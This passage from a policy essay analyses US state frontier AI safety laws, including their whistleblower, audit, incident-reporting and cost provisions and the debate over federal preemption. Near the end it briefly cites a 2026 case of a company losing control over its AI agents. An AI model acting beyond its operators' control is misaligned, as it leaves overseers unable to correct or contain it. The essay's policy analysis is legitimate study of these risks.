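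Whistleblowers need new protection because much dangerous conduct is legal. Federal law already makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving police truthful information about a federal offence, and California's Labor Code protects employees who report violations of the law. But an engineer who warns that her company is about to release a model that can help design a pathogen may not be reporting a violation of anything. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes a warning that risky actions "may not violate any existing laws", from the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. SB 53 itself protects the engineer if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a colleague in another team with the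 same evidence would have to rely on the older laws.

Only Illinois requires an independent audit. From 2028, SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, show the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the findings. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York, which only require a company to describe its use of outside assessors. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has met its duties and followed its plan, not whether the model is safe, so a company could pass with a weak plan.

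Stealing a model's weights is already a crime, both as computer intrusion and as theft of trade secrets. These offences apply to the thief and don't require the owner to protect the weights. Protection matters because the most likely thieves include foreign government hackers, whom American prosecutors can rarely arrest, and a thief who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. The state laws require a developer only to describe how it secures unreleased weights. Of the four laws, only the EU's sets a standard for security, and its requirement of "adequate" protection is vague.

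### What changes for someone planning an attack

SB 53 doesn't require a covered company's model to refuse to help someone start an epidemic. If the company's plan commits it to blocking such requests, it could be fined up to $1 million for removing the filter without changing the plan. It could instead change the plan, if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder to weaken safeguards quietly, but doesn't stop a company from weakening them openly.

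Requiring what leading companies already do may still be worth something. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading companies already followed, and warned that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The warning could be right even though Anthropic has an interest in binding its competitors to practices it already follows.

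The laws do little to help the police find the man sooner. Developers must tell an authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a user asking alarming questions isn't such an incident. The laws would not have required OpenAI to report the user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. They also don't require developers to keep chat logs or make harms traceable, so they add little to the evidence against an attacker.

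Duties on AI developers add to the evidence against them. A large developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It must also keep the unredacted versions of its published documents for five years. After a disaster, these records could help show whether the developer's managers ignored a warning or never received one, which may decide whether they were reckless or negligent. The developer's safety plan could also help a jury decide what a careful company would have done.

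There is no evidence yet that any of these duties has prevented an attack. California must begin publishing anonymized, aggregated summaries of incident reports in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois by 2029. Even complete reports couldn't count the attackers who gave up. Researchers could more easily measure whether models from covered companies refuse dangerous requests more reliably than other companies' models, and whether the difference grew after the laws took effect.

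### What the duties cost

California's Department of Justice expected to spend about 1.1 million dollars on SB 53 in the first year and 2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants, according to the Senate Rules Committee. The committee's analysis does not estimate companies' costs. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost roughly 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk AI system, but that figure concerned uses such as hiring software and is of little use for estimating the costs of a company that trains the largest models.

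In a hypothetical case where compliance took 20 full-time employees costing 500,000 dollars each a year, a developer would spend 10 million dollars annually. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the 500-million-dollar threshold and 0.05 per cent for one with revenue of 20 billion. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering the laws, and in New York a company that fails to file its disclosure statement can owe 1,000 dollars a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

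The main burden on developers may be staff time rather than money. Few people know how to test a model for biological risk, and writing for lawyers takes them away from testing. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told California legislators that SB 53 would make developers plan for speculative misuse instead of dealing with demonstrable harms. It also warned that published details could show attackers where a model's defences are weak. SB 53 lets companies redact such details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. Some of the group's other complaints, such as its worry about start-ups, apply less well to the final law, since few start-ups exceed its revenue threshold of 500 million dollars.

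Every new state law adds work for developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses that the three states use the same core template. Both descriptions are fair. A company could satisfy all three deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, so the laws don't force it to break one to obey another. But it must deal with three agencies and file separate ownership statements in New York and Illinois. New York's new AI office can also write regulations, which may move the state away from the template. All three laws provide for a company to meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, once one exists.

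A developer that writes an honest safety plan for an open-weight model might have to say that it loses control of the model once people download it, and its lawyers might then advise against releasing the model. Researchers and small companies that rely on free models would lose out. The state laws reduce this burden because they don't require a shutdown switch, and because a start-up that adapts somebody else's model doesn't become a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations itself.

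Legislators also had to choose rules before anyone knew what good practice was. Anthropic accepted the computing power threshold as a starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. The states avoided the worst of this problem by letting companies design their own precautions. However, a company can then be fined for breaking an ambitious plan but not for following a weak one, which gives its lawyers a reason to make the promises vague. The Illinois act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but nobody has yet agreed on standards for AI safety.

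### Two arguments that are too short

Even a company that already takes every sensible precaution has to pay for the paperwork that developer duties require, so supporters of these duties are wrong when they argue that redundant rules must be harmless. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, called the bill's requirements minimal compared with what companies were already doing. That is an equally good reason to expect low costs and low benefits. A law that requires what companies already do is useful only if some of them would otherwise stop.

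In the example from the discussion of liability, a precaution cost 5 million dollars and prevented 90 million dollars of expected harm, a net gain of 85 million. If the law's paperwork costs 1 million, the law is worth having when there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that the company keeps the precaution only because of the law (1 ÷ 85). If the paperwork costs 10 million, the chance has to exceed about 12 per cent. That chance depends on how tempted companies are to cut corners and how firmly the law holds them to their plans. SB 53 has a serious weakness on the second point, because its fines are limited and companies can easily amend their plans.

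Rules that help prevent a harm can be useful even when the harm is already illegal, though opponents argue that they are pointless. Accounting fraud was a crime long before 1934, when Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to require audited accounts from listed companies. Congress wanted auditors to catch false figures before investors lost their savings, which a later prosecution could not undo. The comparison also suggests a risk for Illinois, because an audit can reassure people without protecting them. Enron's auditor approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001.

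### Accepting the risk but opposing the bills

Many critics of these laws don't rely on the argument that existing law already covers catastrophic AI misuse. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe but opposed the RAISE Act. The policy analyst Dean Ball took a similar position on SB 1047. In June 2025, the law professor Peter Salib asked why people who believe AI is dangerous so often oppose bills meant to reduce the danger.

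By Salib's account, Frazier objected that the fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general would lack resources, that words such as "appropriate" were ambiguous, and that there might not be enough qualified auditors. Salib didn't dispute these problems, but replied that most of them apply to any law, since almost all laws contain vague words and almost all regulators are short of money. He argued that rejecting a decent bill makes sense only if a better one is likely to follow, and he saw no sign of one in Congress.

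Salib's answer is strong on enforcement budgets but weaker on vagueness. A company accused of lacking "appropriate" safeguards may not know what it should have done, and the possible fine was 10 million dollars or more. Hochul made the same objection, and New York replaced the vague safeguards duty, which would have done most to stop an attack, with specific duties to publish and report. Nothing in the amended act directly requires safeguards.

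Ball argued for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, during the fight over SB 1047. He argued that supporters of acting immediately had to believe that models would jump from harmless to catastrophic in one generation, that nobody would have them under control, and that governments would do nothing for the 6 to 18 months that jump took. He found the first plausible and the other two unlikely. He expected Washington to act quickly once evidence appeared, and thought it would pass a better law and was a more suitable government to do so than California's.

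If the three probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, multiplying them gives only a 3 per cent chance of all three, which supports the argument. But a 3 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is an expected loss of 30 billion dollars, which would justify a good deal of paperwork if it reduced the risk. These probabilities are invented, and Ball might choose lower ones.

Events since then have partly supported him. California, New York and Illinois responded to the growing evidence. However, Congress doesn't appear to have passed a comparable law, and OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in 2026 suggests that he was too confident about how well companies control the models they run themselves. Ball also admitted that there were no good statistics on how quickly companies notice and stop malicious use. Someone who wants to wait for better evidence therefore has good reason to support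 reporting duties, and could reasonably want them to cover more than the state laws do.

### Whether Congress should override the states

The existing-law argument had a larger role in the next dispute, over whether states should be allowed to make such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. It made exceptions for some laws of general application and for any provision that carried a criminal penalty. The bill in effect adopted the existing-law argument, since a state could still have prosecuted a person who used AI to commit a crime but could not have made a developer publish a safety plan. The criminal exception could also have weakened the ban, because a state might have kept its duties on developers by threatening to jail people who ignored them.

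Salib thought the ban was premature because no state had yet passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, so there was no patchwork of state laws to fix. He expected later states to copy the first good law, and Congress could still step in if they didn't. So far New York and Illinois have largely copied California's law. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

The White House then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money. Government Technology reported the funding threat when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep enforcing their general laws, including those against fraud. Adam Thierer had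 recommended a similar division to Congress in 2025.

Proponents of overriding state AI laws correctly say that general laws would still constrain AI companies. But the federal bans on biological weapons, terrorism and computer intrusion apply in every state whether or not it regulates developers, so they don't show which government should write rules for developers, or whether there should be any. The better argument for a single federal law is that companies sell the same model in all fifty states. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, also prefers federal rules for that reason. That argument supports replacing state duties with federal ones, but not removing them without a replacement, as the House bill would have done.
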